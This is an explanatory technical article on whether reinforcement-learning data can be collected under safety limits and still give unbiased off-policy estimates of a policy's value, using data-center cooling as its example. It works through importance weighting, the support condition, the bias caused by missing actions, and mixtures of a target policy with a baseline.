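# Whether Safe Data Collection Can Yield Unbiased Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning

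## Policy evaluation, safety limits and the question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a particular policy would earn. This requires data, which is collected by taking actions, and some actions cause harm. Safe data collection is the study of how to gather the data while keeping the harm under a limit.

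Cooling uses about 30 to 40% of a typical data center's energy, so operators have a reason to replace their hand-tuned controllers with learned policies. But a policy that runs the fans too low can overheat the servers. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to control air-cooling units in a commercial data center in China. At first the operator let them control only 4 of the 11 units in a room. After those trials went well, they moved to 6 units and then all 11. Over about 2,000 hours, the policy cut cooling energy by 14 to 21% with no safety violation.

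A production data center can't allow any temperature violations, so the team ran its wider comparison with other methods on a testbed of 22 servers and one cooling unit. Two of those methods saved energy but did poorly at keeping the air in front of the servers below its temperature threshold. Testing them in the commercial data center would have put working servers at risk.

Other groups describe the same problem. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives unsafe thermal conditions and breaches of service requirements as reasons for training against a simulator instead of live equipment. According to *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023), the risk is highest early on, while the policy is still exploring, whereas the rule-based controllers it would replace have performed acceptably for years. *Digital Twin-Based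 Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) still lists safety during exploration as an obstacle.

An old controller's records can be a poor basis for evaluating a new policy. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had most of a year of such records for their work on live building-cooling plants, but the old controller was deterministic and many of its settings never changed in the dataset. A model could predict the results of those settings well and still be useless on the settings the new policy would choose. New data came slowly, at one sample every five minutes, or around 300 a day.

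Data collection therefore has to depart from the old controller, but how far and in what way is still open. Can it obey a safety limit and still give an estimate of the new policy's performance that is correct on average? The answer depends mainly on the kind of safety limit, and people use "safety limit" to mean at least seven different things.

### Actions, rewards and costs

In the simplest setting each decision stands alone. A user opens a music app, the app recommends a playlist, and the user either plays it or does not. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and a contextual bandit problem when the decision-maker first sees some information (the context) about the user or the circumstances. A policy π gives each action *a* a probability π(*a*|*x*) in each context *x*. If *p*(*x*) is the frequency of the context and *r*(*x*, *a*) the average reward of the action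 in it, the policy's value is its expected reward:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)$$

Cooling does not fit this form, because a fan setting now affects the temperature an hour from now. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, the policy picks an action, the environment returns a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the data center of Zhan and colleagues the state was a list of around 80 readings, mostly temperatures and the working conditions of the cooling units, and for a room with 11 units an action consisted of 22 numbers, a fan speed and a valve opening for each. A run of *T* steps is an episode, and the value of a policy is the expected total reward over one:

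$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1+R_2+\dots+R_T\right]$$

To model safety, researchers usually assign each step a cost, a number that measures harm separately from reward. This gives a constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy has an expected total cost as well as a value. Some work on bandits instead treats harm as lost reward.

The target policy is the one whose value the evaluator wants to know. The behavior policy is the one that runs and collects the data; people who work on recommender systems call it the logging policy. A baseline policy is one already in use that everyone accepts as safe, such as the old cooling controller.

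### Estimating a value from another policy's data

On-policy evaluation uses the target policy as the behavior policy, running it for a number of episodes and averaging the total rewards. This method is simple and correct on average, but it exposes the system to any harm the target causes. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by a different policy. It is used when running the target is costly or risky, and *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives health care and education as examples. The data are often old, fixed logs, but in the setting considered here, the evaluator can design a behavior policy for the purpose.

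The behavior policy takes actions in different proportions from the target, so a plain average of its rewards would estimate its own value. The usual correction is the importance weight, the target's probability of the action divided by the behavior policy's. Suppose the target takes an action 60% of the time and the behavior policy only 20%. The action turns up in the data a third as often as it should, and each reward that follows it counts three times. Writing *b* for the behavior policy, the estimate from *N* one-step decisions is

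$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{b(A_i\mid X_i)}\,R_i$$

The importance-weighted estimator, also known as inverse propensity weighting, is correct on average under the support condition, meaning that the behavior policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy might take. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, favor it because it needs only the observed rewards and the two policies' action probabilities. It doesn't use a model of how users respond, so it avoids the errors such a model could introduce.

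With sequences the weights multiply. The chance that the target would have produced the first five actions of an episode, relative to the behavior policy's chance, is the product of five ratios. One could multiply the total reward of the episode by the product for the whole episode. But a reward at step 5 cannot depend on what happens at step 50, so it needs only the ratios up to its own step. The per-decision estimator, which Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, use in their method SCOPE, weights each reward in this way:

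$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(A^i_k\mid S^i_k)}{b(A^i_k\mid S^i_k)}\right)R^i_{t+1}$$

Both versions are correct on average, and the per-decision version often varies less from one dataset to the next, as *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) explains. Its variance can still grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For example, a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 1,024, so a single unusual episode can dominate the average.

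### Bias, variance and the case for unbiasedness

Imagine repeating the entire data collection many times and computing the estimate afresh each time. The bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true value, and the estimator is unbiased if the difference is zero. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines the two:

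$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

An unbiased estimate can therefore be far off in any one run, and a biased one can be more accurate. Suppose one estimator has no bias and a variance of 9/*N*, while another has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 4/*N*. With 100 observations, their mean squared errors are 0.09 and 0.05, so the biased estimator is more accurate. The errors are equal at 500 observations. With 10,000, they are 0.0009 and 0.0104, and nearly all of the second error comes from bias. Douglas and colleagues make the general point that more data reduces the variance but does not change the bias.

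They also describe an extreme case that shows why mean squared error alone can mislead. If the behavior policy takes only actions that the target policy never takes, every importance weight is zero, so the estimate is always zero and has no variance. In a small sample with many actions, it may have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased but noisy estimate, even though it contains no information about the target policy.

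Evaluators have further reasons to want unbiasedness, including the decision that the estimate informs. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) introduced the SEPEC framework in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*. They estimate the difference in value between a target policy and a baseline, and they concentrate on unbiased estimators because the variance is then closely tied to both the mean squared error and the power of a statistical test of whether the target is better.

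Bias in an estimate also affects the safety guarantees that rely on it. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies under a safety constraint that they had to estimate from trial runs. They proved that if a policy starts out safe, its constraint violation during training stays below a bound with high probability. Part of the bound comes from sampling error and vanishes as the number of runs grows, but the part that comes from the estimator's bias remains. The result suggests compensating by tightening the constraint by the size of the bound. In practice, the team did use biased estimates to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. Engineers can allow for a bias that is small and known, but the data often cannot reveal how large a bias is, particularly when it comes from actions that nobody took.

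There is, however, a practical case for accepting some bias. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, is biased but has lower variance, and its bias disappears as the amount of data grows. Many evaluators would accept that bias when episodes are long and data are scarce.

### Kinds of safety limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint for a policy in training. The list of constraints for data collection overlaps with this one but puts more emphasis on comparisons with another policy.

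| Limit | What the data collection must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Average, relative to the target | Expected cost is at most a set multiple of the target's |
| Average, relative to a baseline | Expected performance stays within a set margin of the baseline's |
| Average, absolute | Expected cost stays below a fixed number |
| For every possible reward function | The comparison with the baseline holds whatever the true rewards are |
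| Cumulative budget | After every episode, the running total stays within a set margin of the baseline's |
| Hard | Certain actions never happen |
| Whole-run | The probability of any accident, from first action to last, stays below a set level |

Average limits are the most popular, partly because expected damage has the same mathematical form as expected reward. They permit a dangerous action if it is rare enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move to the right ends both. If damage is capped at 5 in every episode, the best policy moves left five times and then right. If only the average is capped at 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 at each step, so a sixth of its episodes have no damage and about 13% have more than 10 units.

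For one-step problems, Chen and colleagues consider a behavior policy safe if its expected cost in each state is at most (1 + ε) times the target policy's. They chose a relative limit partly because there may be no policy that satisfies a fixed threshold. However, a relative limit is loose when the target policy is itself dangerous.

When a safety limit is set relative to the policy currently in use, its strictness depends on how well that policy performs. In SafeOD, the design from *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) require the behavior policy to earn at least a fraction α, such as 95%, of the production policy's expected reward. Because the rewards of untried actions are unknown, they require this for every possible reward function, as do Wan and colleagues. Both papers relax the requirement when earlier data narrow the range of possible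 rewards.

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) uses a safety measure where higher is better. After each episode, the total expected performance so far on this measure must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have accumulated. A riskier episode is therefore allowed if earlier, cautious ones have built up enough margin.

A single installation can have both hard limits, which allow no violations, and soft limits, which allow some. The cooling system in Luo and colleagues' work had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions without exception. It also had 24 constraints on sensor readings, for which the building managers accepted a small amount of violation.

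Another kind of safety limit caps the probability of an accident. For robots, Mestres and colleagues cap the chance of any collision during an episode, and they stress that this is not equivalent to capping expected total cost. The chance of entering an unsafe state at least once is never greater than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a cap on that expected number also caps the chance. The converse does not hold, because a 1% chance of an accident that lasts 500 steps means an expected five unsafe steps.

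A whole-run limit applies the requirement to the entire data collection instead of one episode, which makes it far stricter. If each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 independent episodes is about 63%.

### The two-action example

The effect of these limits is easiest to see in a very small problem. There is a single decision, no context and no randomness in the rewards. The target policy takes an ordinary action, with reward 1, with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 it takes a dangerous action, with reward −100. Its value is

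$$V(\pi)=0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=0.99-1=-0.01$$

In a typical hundred decisions, the target gains 99 from the ordinary action and loses 100 on the dangerous one.

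## What an unbiased estimate needs from the data

In the two-action example, running the target policy means taking the dangerous action about once in every hundred decisions. Suppose the evaluator instead runs a behavior policy that takes it once in a thousand. The importance weight of the ordinary action is then 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and the weight of the dangerous action is 0.01/0.001, or 10. The expected estimate is

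$$0.999\times\frac{0.99}{0.999}\times 1+0.001\times 10\times(-100)=0.99-1=-0.01$$

Suppose the target policy takes a safe action with reward 1 with probability 0.99 and a harmful action with reward −100 with probability 0.01, so its true value is −0.01. If the data-collection policy takes the harmful action with probability 0.001, it does only a tenth of the expected harm. Weighting each harmful outcome by 10 corrects for the difference, and the expected estimate is −0.01. With a probability of one in a million, the weight would be 10,000 and the expected estimate would still be −0.01. At a probability of zero, the harmful action never appears in the data, and the expected estimate jumps to 0.99.

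A small dataset rarely shows whether a design takes the dangerous action one time in a thousand or never, but only the first design gives an unbiased estimate. At one in a thousand, about 90% of datasets of 100 decisions contain no dangerous action, and each of these gives an estimate of 0.991. A dataset with one dangerous action gives about −9.02. No single estimate is close to the true value of −0.01, but the average over all possible datasets equals it. If the design never takes the dangerous action, no dataset gives a large negative estimate, so the average is too high.

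### Why the weights give the right average

The general proof takes a few lines. Fix a context *x* and let *b* be the behavior policy, whose probabilities the evaluator knows. Only actions with a positive probability under *b* can appear in the data, so the expected weighted reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{b(A\mid x)}R\right]=\sum_{a:\,b(a\mid x)>0} b(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{b(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a)=\sum_{a:\,b(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)$$

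The behavior policy's probabilities cancel. The last sum leaves out the actions that *b* never takes, but under the support condition the target never takes them either, so their terms would be zero and the sum is the target's expected reward in context *x*. Averaging over contexts gives *V*(π), and averaging over *N* decisions leaves the expectation unchanged.

The proof allows any amount of noise in the rewards, but it requires the true action probabilities and assumes that earlier results do not affect how the data are collected.

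The support condition concerns one particular target policy. Douglas and colleagues call it weak overlap. Under strong overlap, the behavior policy gives every available action a positive probability, so an evaluator can assess any target policy from the same data. Weak overlap is much more convenient for safety because the behavior policy can leave out every dangerous action that this target would never take.

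Ordinary records often don't meet even the weak version of this requirement. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) names two common causes, a deterministic logging policy and actions that did not exist when the data were collected. A deterministic policy takes one action in each context, so its records can be used to evaluate only a target policy that makes the same choices. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of missing support. The old building controllers in Luo and colleagues' work were deterministic.

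The missing actions are also unlikely to be random. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that operators tend to give zero probability to actions with low rewards, since this limits the effect of data collection on users. A safety limit also tends to remove low-reward actions, and their rewards matter most to the evaluation.

### Sequences of decisions

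In a sequence, the probability of a history of states and actions also depends on the environment's transition probabilities. These are the same under both policies, so dividing the target policy's probability of the history by the behavior policy's cancels them and leaves the product of the importance weights. The one-step proof therefore also holds for whole histories, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

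The behavior policy must be able to produce every history that the target policy can produce, so it must also be able to reach every state the target can reach. This doesn't require a separate assumption if the behavior policy can take every action the target might take in each of those states. Both policies start from the same initial states, so the behavior policy can reach any state the target can reach after one action, and likewise after any number of actions.

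Chen and colleagues prove the result for the per-decision estimator by working backward from the last step. That step is a one-step problem, so the one-step proof covers it. At the step before, the weighted future rewards already average to the true value of the next state. Adding that value to the immediate reward makes this step a one-step problem too, and the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

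A missing action is a bigger problem in a sequence of decisions because the data also lacks everything that would have followed it. If the cooling policy being evaluated sometimes lets a room warm up and then cools it back down, a behavior policy that never lets the room warm up collects no data on the recovery, even though every action in the recovery may be safe.

The size of the bias depends on the estimator. Suppose an episode has ten steps with a reward of 1 at each, and the target policy takes a forbidden action at the last step with probability 0.1. The true value is 10. The per-decision estimator loses a tenth of the last reward and averages 9.9. An estimator that multiplies each episode's total reward by its full product of weights averages 9, because it loses all ten rewards from a tenth of the target's episodes. *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models with reinforcement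 learning, derives the general formula for the second estimator's bias. To compute it, multiply the total reward of each history that only the target can produce by that history's probability under the target, add up the results, and take the negative.

Theorists often assume more than reachability by limiting the ratio between how often the target policy visits any state-action pair and how often the behavior policy does. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) separates this assumption into a condition on the states and a condition on the actions. Such limits help control the variance, but an unbiased estimate over a fixed number of steps requires only that the behavior policy have a positive probability of reaching every state-action pair the target policy can reach.

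### The bias from missing actions

When the support condition fails, the proof above shows what the estimator measures instead: the target's expected reward from supported actions alone. Subtracting the true value gives Proposition 1 of Sachdeva and colleagues:

$$\text{bias}=-\sum_x p(x)\sum_{a:\,b(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)$$

If the behavior policy in the two-action example never takes the dangerous action, the bias is −0.01 × (−100) = 1. The expected estimate is 0.99 and the true value is −0.01, so a policy with a negative average return appears to have a positive one.

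The error cannot be detected from the data. Every decision has a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.99, so every dataset gives an estimate of exactly 0.99. The estimate has no variance, and a standard confidence interval would shrink to a single wrong number. The software will not crash either. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) notes that the formula never divides by zero, since an action with zero probability never appears in the data.

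The average weight at least provides a check for missing support. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight plus the target's probability of taking missing actions equals 1. Here the average weight is 0.99, so the target puts 1% of its probability on missing actions. The check needs only the logged probabilities, which helps when there are too many contexts and actions to list. But it measures only how often the target takes missing actions, not their rewards, and in this case that 1% is the difference between a profit and a loss.

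The error is in the opposite direction when the missing actions have positive rewards. If a music app scores a play as 1 and anything else as 0, leaving actions out can only lower the expected estimate. Thomas and colleagues rescale each episode's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, then compute a lower confidence bound, a number that the target policy's true value exceeds with a chosen probability. Because missing actions lower the estimate, the bound still holds without the support condition, though it may be too low to be useful.

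Leaving an action out of the sum is the same as giving it a reward of zero, so the direction of the error depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which is often an arbitrary choice. Suppose we add 200 to both rewards in the example, so that the ordinary action earns 201 and the dangerous one 100. The true value is now 199.99 and the expected estimate is 0.99 × 201 = 198.99, an underestimate by 1. The shift reverses the sign of the bias without changing the decision problem. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], and policies trained on the plain importance-weighted estimate became much worse.

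The bias can also decide which policy gets chosen. Suppose a developer estimates the value of every candidate policy from the same data and picks the highest. Theorem 1 of Sachdeva and colleagues concerns sets of candidates that include the logging policy itself. For any such set, there are rewards under which the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by at least

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\times\max_{\pi}\,\Pr(\pi\text{ takes a missing action})$$

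This holds even with unlimited data. The printed proof covers rewards of zero or more, where the developer wrongly passes over good actions that the logging policy never tried.

The opposite case is more worrying for safety, and the paper illustrates it with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy puts a probability of 0.6 or more on missing actions, the developer may choose it. We can reconstruct this threshold by assuming that missing actions have a reward of −1, so that at a probability of 0.6 they account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value. The estimator drops that part and returns −0.1, the same value as the good policy. With slightly more probability on missing actions, the bad policy can score higher than the good one.

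### Why no other estimator avoids the bias

Importance weighting might be the wrong tool here, but a short argument applies to all the alternatives, including models that predict the reward of each action and combinations of such models with importance weights.

Take two environments that are identical except for the reward of the dangerous action. In environment A it is −100, and in environment B it is 0. The target's value is −0.01 in A and 0.99 in B. Now collect data in any way that never takes the dangerous action. The two environments behave identically, so they produce the same data with the same probabilities. An estimator can use only the data and what the evaluator knows beforehand, so its average estimate is some number *m* that is the same in both. The two biases are

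$$m-(-0.01)=m+0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad m-0.99$$

The estimate's biases in environments A and B differ by exactly 1, so they cannot both be zero, and at least one is 0.5 or more in size. The best compromise is *m* = 0.49, which is wrong by 0.5 in both environments. A neural network trained on data from the ordinary action would output some prediction for the dangerous one, but its average prediction would be the same in A and B.

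Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, published a more general version for bandits without contexts. Let *B* be any set of actions, let π(*B*) be the target's probability of taking one of them, and let average rewards range from 0 to *R*. For every estimator there is an environment in which

$$\text{mean squared error}\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,R^2\,\pi(B)^2\,\Pr(\text{no action from }B\text{ in the data})$$

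With a reward range of 100 and a target probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.25 if the dangerous action is never taken, which equals the square of the 0.5 bias. Collecting more data does not change this bound.

The bound from the two-environment argument shrinks toward zero as data accumulate if the behavior policy has even a small positive probability of taking the dangerous action. If it takes that action with probability 0.001 at each decision, the chance that 1,000 decisions include none is about 37%, and the bound falls to 0.09. After 10,000 decisions the bound is about 0.00001, though other sources of error remain.

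Statisticians describe the problem as one of identification. A quantity is identified if enough data would determine it. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) divides a target policy's value into the part that comes from supported actions, which the data identify, and the part that comes from other actions, which they do not. The paper gives a range for the second part instead of a single estimate.

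The argument assumes that the evaluator can't rule out either environment in advance. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) also concludes that old data alone generally cannot remove the bias, unless the data are enough to learn the reward models. For instance, if an action's reward is known to be a linear function of the context, data on that action from some contexts can reveal its reward in others where it was never observed.

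### Skipping an action whose contribution is known to be zero

SCOPE, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a condition weaker than full support. In a one-step problem, the behavior policy can skip an action if

$$\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)=0$$

The ordinary support condition requires the first factor to be zero, but here it is enough for either factor to be zero. The proof is the same as before, because the sum over supported actions omits only terms that are zero. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) credits the result to Art Owen's 2013 text on Monte Carlo methods.

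For sequences, Chen and colleagues replace the immediate reward with the action's expected return, which is the average total reward the target policy would collect from that action to the end of the episode. The backward proof still works because each step leaves out only actions whose expected return is zero. Liu and colleagues use a stricter condition, which also rules out skipping an action if what follows it varies randomly. For example, an action that leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1 can have an expected return of zero. The behavior policy may then skip it under Chen and colleagues' condition but not under Liu and colleagues' condition. Both conditions give unbiased estimates.

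The relaxation depends on using the per-decision estimator. If the forbidden last action in the ten-step episode has a reward of 0 instead of 1, the true value is 9.9. The per-decision estimator still averages 9.9, so it is now unbiased. The estimator that weights whole episodes still averages 9, because it discards the nine earlier rewards along with the zero.

To use the condition, the evaluator has to know that an action's expected return is zero before anyone has taken it. That knowledge already rules out one of the environments in the two-environment argument, so the condition doesn't get around the argument.

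In the two-action example, the dangerous action has a reward of −100, so the condition doesn't apply as it stands. But if the evaluator knows this reward in advance, they can add 100 to every reward, which makes the ordinary action worth 101 and the dangerous one worth 0. The behavior policy can then skip the dangerous action. Every decision gives a weighted reward of 0.99 × 101 = 99.99, and subtracting the added 100 gives the exact value, −0.01, with no variance.

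The evaluator supplied all the information about the dangerous action. If its real reward were −300, the target's true value would be −2.01, but the procedure would still return −0.01. In general, the error is the target's probability of taking the missing action multiplied by the mistake in that action's assumed reward. Adding 100 and subtracting it later has the same effect on the average as assigning −100 to the action nobody took. A single shift handles only one value, so if several missing actions have different known rewards, the evaluator has to enter each one separately.

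Knowledge of this kind sometimes exists because people often design the reward themselves. They may have set a fixed penalty for an accident, or a robot's episode may end when it falls, with no reward from then on. In the robot's case, an action that is certain to make it fall immediately has an expected return of zero by design, so the behavior policy can leave that action out.

But in a sequence, knowing the penalty for an action isn't enough, because the return also includes the rewards that follow under the target policy. Overheating a server might carry a fixed penalty, but its effect on the next few hours of operation may be unknown. The condition also applies separately to each quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. The robot's fall may not affect the reward but may add a lot to repair costs. Data without falls could then bias the estimate of the target's repair costs without biasing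 the estimate of its reward.

### Fixed counts instead of random choices

So far the behavior policy has chosen its actions at random with known probabilities. In a simple bandit with no contexts, the evaluator can do without the randomness by deciding in advance how many times to take each action. The estimate is the average reward of each action, weighted by the target's probability of taking it:

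$$\hat V=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bar R_a$$

Each average is an unbiased estimate of that action's expected reward, so the weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the target's value. In the two-action example, every dataset with 999 ordinary actions and one dangerous action gives an estimate of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. If each of the 1,000 decisions instead had a 0.001 probability of being the dangerous action, importance-weighted estimates would have a standard deviation of about 1, mostly because the number of dangerous actions would vary by chance.

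The counts do have to be fixed. Li and colleagues analyze the same formula when the behavior policy picks actions at random, so that an action might by chance get no samples at all. They set its average reward to zero in that case, and this makes the estimator slightly biased. The bias comes only from datasets where an action is absent:

$$\text{bias}=-\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,\bigl(1-b(a)\bigr)^n$$

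If each of 1,000 random decisions has a 0.001 probability of choosing the dangerous action, about 37% of datasets will not contain that action, and the average estimate will be 0.36 instead of −0.01. This bias disappears as the data grow, but importance weighting on the same data would be unbiased even at this sample size.

Taking each action a fixed number of times suits only a narrow class of problems. When contexts arrive at random, the evaluator can't schedule a set number of trials in each one, and many contexts may appear only once. In sequential problems, the evaluator doesn't choose which states come up. Rewards must also stay stable over time, or an action scheduled at night would get credit or blame for the effects of cooler air. Randomizing actions with known probabilities handles all of these difficulties more easily.

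Fixing in advance how many times each action is taken does not avoid the dangerous action either. Without prior knowledge, a schedule must include that action at least once to give an unbiased estimate, so the action is certain to be taken. If each decision instead selects it at random with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that it is never taken in 1,000 decisions.

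## Which safety limits leave room for an unbiased estimate

The support condition sets no minimum probability, so a safety limit permits an unbiased estimate if it allows dangerous actions that are rare enough. Hard limits generally don't allow them, but average limits nearly always do, as a very simple design shows.

### Mixing the target with a baseline

A mixture policy follows the target part of the time and the baseline the rest. Wan and colleagues call this arguably the most popular way to explore safely. Suppose a random draw at the start of each episode picks the target with probability λ, and the chosen policy then runs until the episode ends. If the baseline's expected cost is *c*₀, the target's is *c*₁ and the limit is *L*, the mixture is safe when

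$$(1-\lambda)c_0+\lambda c_1\le L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda\le\frac{L-c_0}{c_1-c_0}$$

If the baseline policy has a cost of 0.01, the target policy has a cost of 0.05, and the limit is 0.014, the target can run in at most one episode out of ten (0.004/0.04 = 0.1).

In a one-step problem, the mixture takes each action at least λ times as often as the target does. Any positive share therefore satisfies the support condition, and it also puts a ceiling on the importance weights. Writing *b*₀ for the baseline's probabilities,

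$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi(a\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,b_0(a\mid x)}\le\frac1\lambda$$

At a share of 0.1, no observation counts more than ten times.

The construction works with any baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit *L*, whether or not it is the policy now in use. If the lowest-cost policy has an expected cost of exactly *L*, the evaluator can use only the lowest-cost actions, and the average limit becomes a hard one. This happens when an operator caps expected cost at zero. Costs can't be negative, so a zero average rules out every action with any chance of harm.

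The same calculation gives a share for each of the other average limits, assuming the target does worse than the baseline. A result above 1 means the target can run in every episode.

| Limit | Largest share of target episodes |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 + ε times the target's | 1 |
| Expected reward at most *m* below the baseline's | *m* / (baseline's value − target's value) |
| Expected cost at most *L* | (*L* − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀) |
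| At least a fraction α of the baseline's reward, whatever the rewards are | At least 1 − α |
| Chance of an accident in an episode at most δ | (δ − baseline's chance) / (target's chance − baseline's chance) |

If rewards are never negative, a mixture that runs the baseline with probability α and the target otherwise earns, in expectation, at least α times the baseline's reward. The target can therefore have a share of 1 − α for every such reward function. The cumulative budget of Mukherjee and colleagues also leaves room for an unbiased estimate, because a running total of expected performance stays within its margin if every episode does.

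A limit on the probability of an accident fits the formula because that probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 when there is an accident and 0 otherwise. Mestres and colleagues write their collision limit in this form. If the baseline has an accident in 0.1% of episodes, the target in 2%, and the limit is 0.5%, the target's share can be at most 0.4/1.9, or about 21%. Wachi and colleagues note that finding the best policy under such a limit is hard, and that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. An evaluator who only mixes two existing policies does not have to search for the best one.

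The survey also covers limits on the expected cost at each time step. The mixture's expected cost at each step is again a weighted average of the two policies' expected costs, so the evaluator can compute the largest share allowed at each step and use the smallest of these.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the target's cost, which is hard to know for a policy that has never run. The evaluator can safely substitute the highest cost an episode could have. If that is 1, the estimate in the example is still unbiased, but the share of episodes that run the target falls from 0.1 to 0.004/0.99, or about one in 250.

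The choice of exploring policy also affects how often the dangerous action is taken. Zhu and Kveton describe a common industry practice of sending 95% of traffic to the production policy and spreading the rest at random over all actions. If the baseline in the two-action example always takes the ordinary action, random exploration at 5% would take the dangerous action in 2.5% of decisions, more often than the target itself does. Mixing in the target at 5% would take it in only 0.05%.

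A safety limit defined as a fraction of the baseline's reward depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, as does the bias from missing actions. On the original scale, the random design earns about −1.5 per decision and the baseline earns 1, so the design fails a test that requires 95% of the baseline's reward. If the evaluator first rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1, the design earns 97.5% of the baseline's reward and passes.

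### Weighting data from two policies

The evaluator can average the total rewards from only the target policy's episodes. This is on-policy evaluation with a smaller sample, so it is unbiased and needs no action probabilities. It is best to fix the number of target episodes in advance, because choosing the policy at random for each episode may produce none. With ten episodes and a 0.1 chance of using the target policy in each, that happens 35% of the time.

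Alternatively, the evaluator can pool all the data and compute importance weights from the mixture's probabilities. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) shows that these weights give an unbiased estimate whether the designer draws a policy at random for each run or fixes the number of runs per policy. The variance can differ between the two cases.

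A natural third method fails. Suppose the evaluator weights each observation by the probability under the policy that happened to produce it. In the two-action example, the baseline always takes the ordinary action, so each of its decisions has a weight of 0.99 and contributes 0.99. The target's own decisions have a weight of 1 and average −0.01. With a share of 0.1, the expected estimate is

$$0.1\times(-0.01)+0.9\times0.99=0.89$$

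instead of −0.01. This method is unbiased only if each policy supports the target separately, and the baseline doesn't. The mixture's weights need only the average of the policies to support the target, as *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) proves.

Neither of the two valid methods always has the lower variance. With *N* decisions in the two-action example, using only the target's own decisions gives a variance of about 1,010/*N*, and pooling gives about 1,001/*N*, so the baseline's data hardly help. If the two policies nearly always chose the same action and rewards were noisy, pooling would use almost all the observations instead of a tenth of them, and could cut the variance nearly tenfold. But if both actions always gave a reward of 1, the average from the target's own decisions would be exactly right, while the pooled estimate would still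 vary because its weights vary.

*Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) derives the lowest-variance combination in a class that contains both methods. It subtracts a correction from the pooled estimate. The correction averages zero but tends to move with the estimate's random error. For two policies, it needs only a two-by-two matrix and two other numbers, all of which the evaluator can estimate from the data. If the evaluator estimates these from one part of the data and computes the final estimate from another, the result stays unbiased and reaches the lowest variance in large samples.

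### The price of rarity

Safety has a price in variance under either method. Suppose the behavior policy in the two-action example takes the dangerous action with probability β. The average squared value of a weighted reward, its second moment, is

$$\frac{0.99^2}{1-\beta}\times1^2+\frac{0.01^2}{\beta}\times100^2\approx\frac{0.98}{1-\beta}+\frac1\beta$$

The target's value is so close to zero that this nearly equals the variance of a single observation, which determines how many decisions the evaluator needs for an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1.

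| How often the dangerous action is taken | Second moment | Decisions needed | Dangerous actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the target itself) | 101 | 10,100 | 101 |
| 0.5% | 201 | 20,100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 100,100 | 100 |

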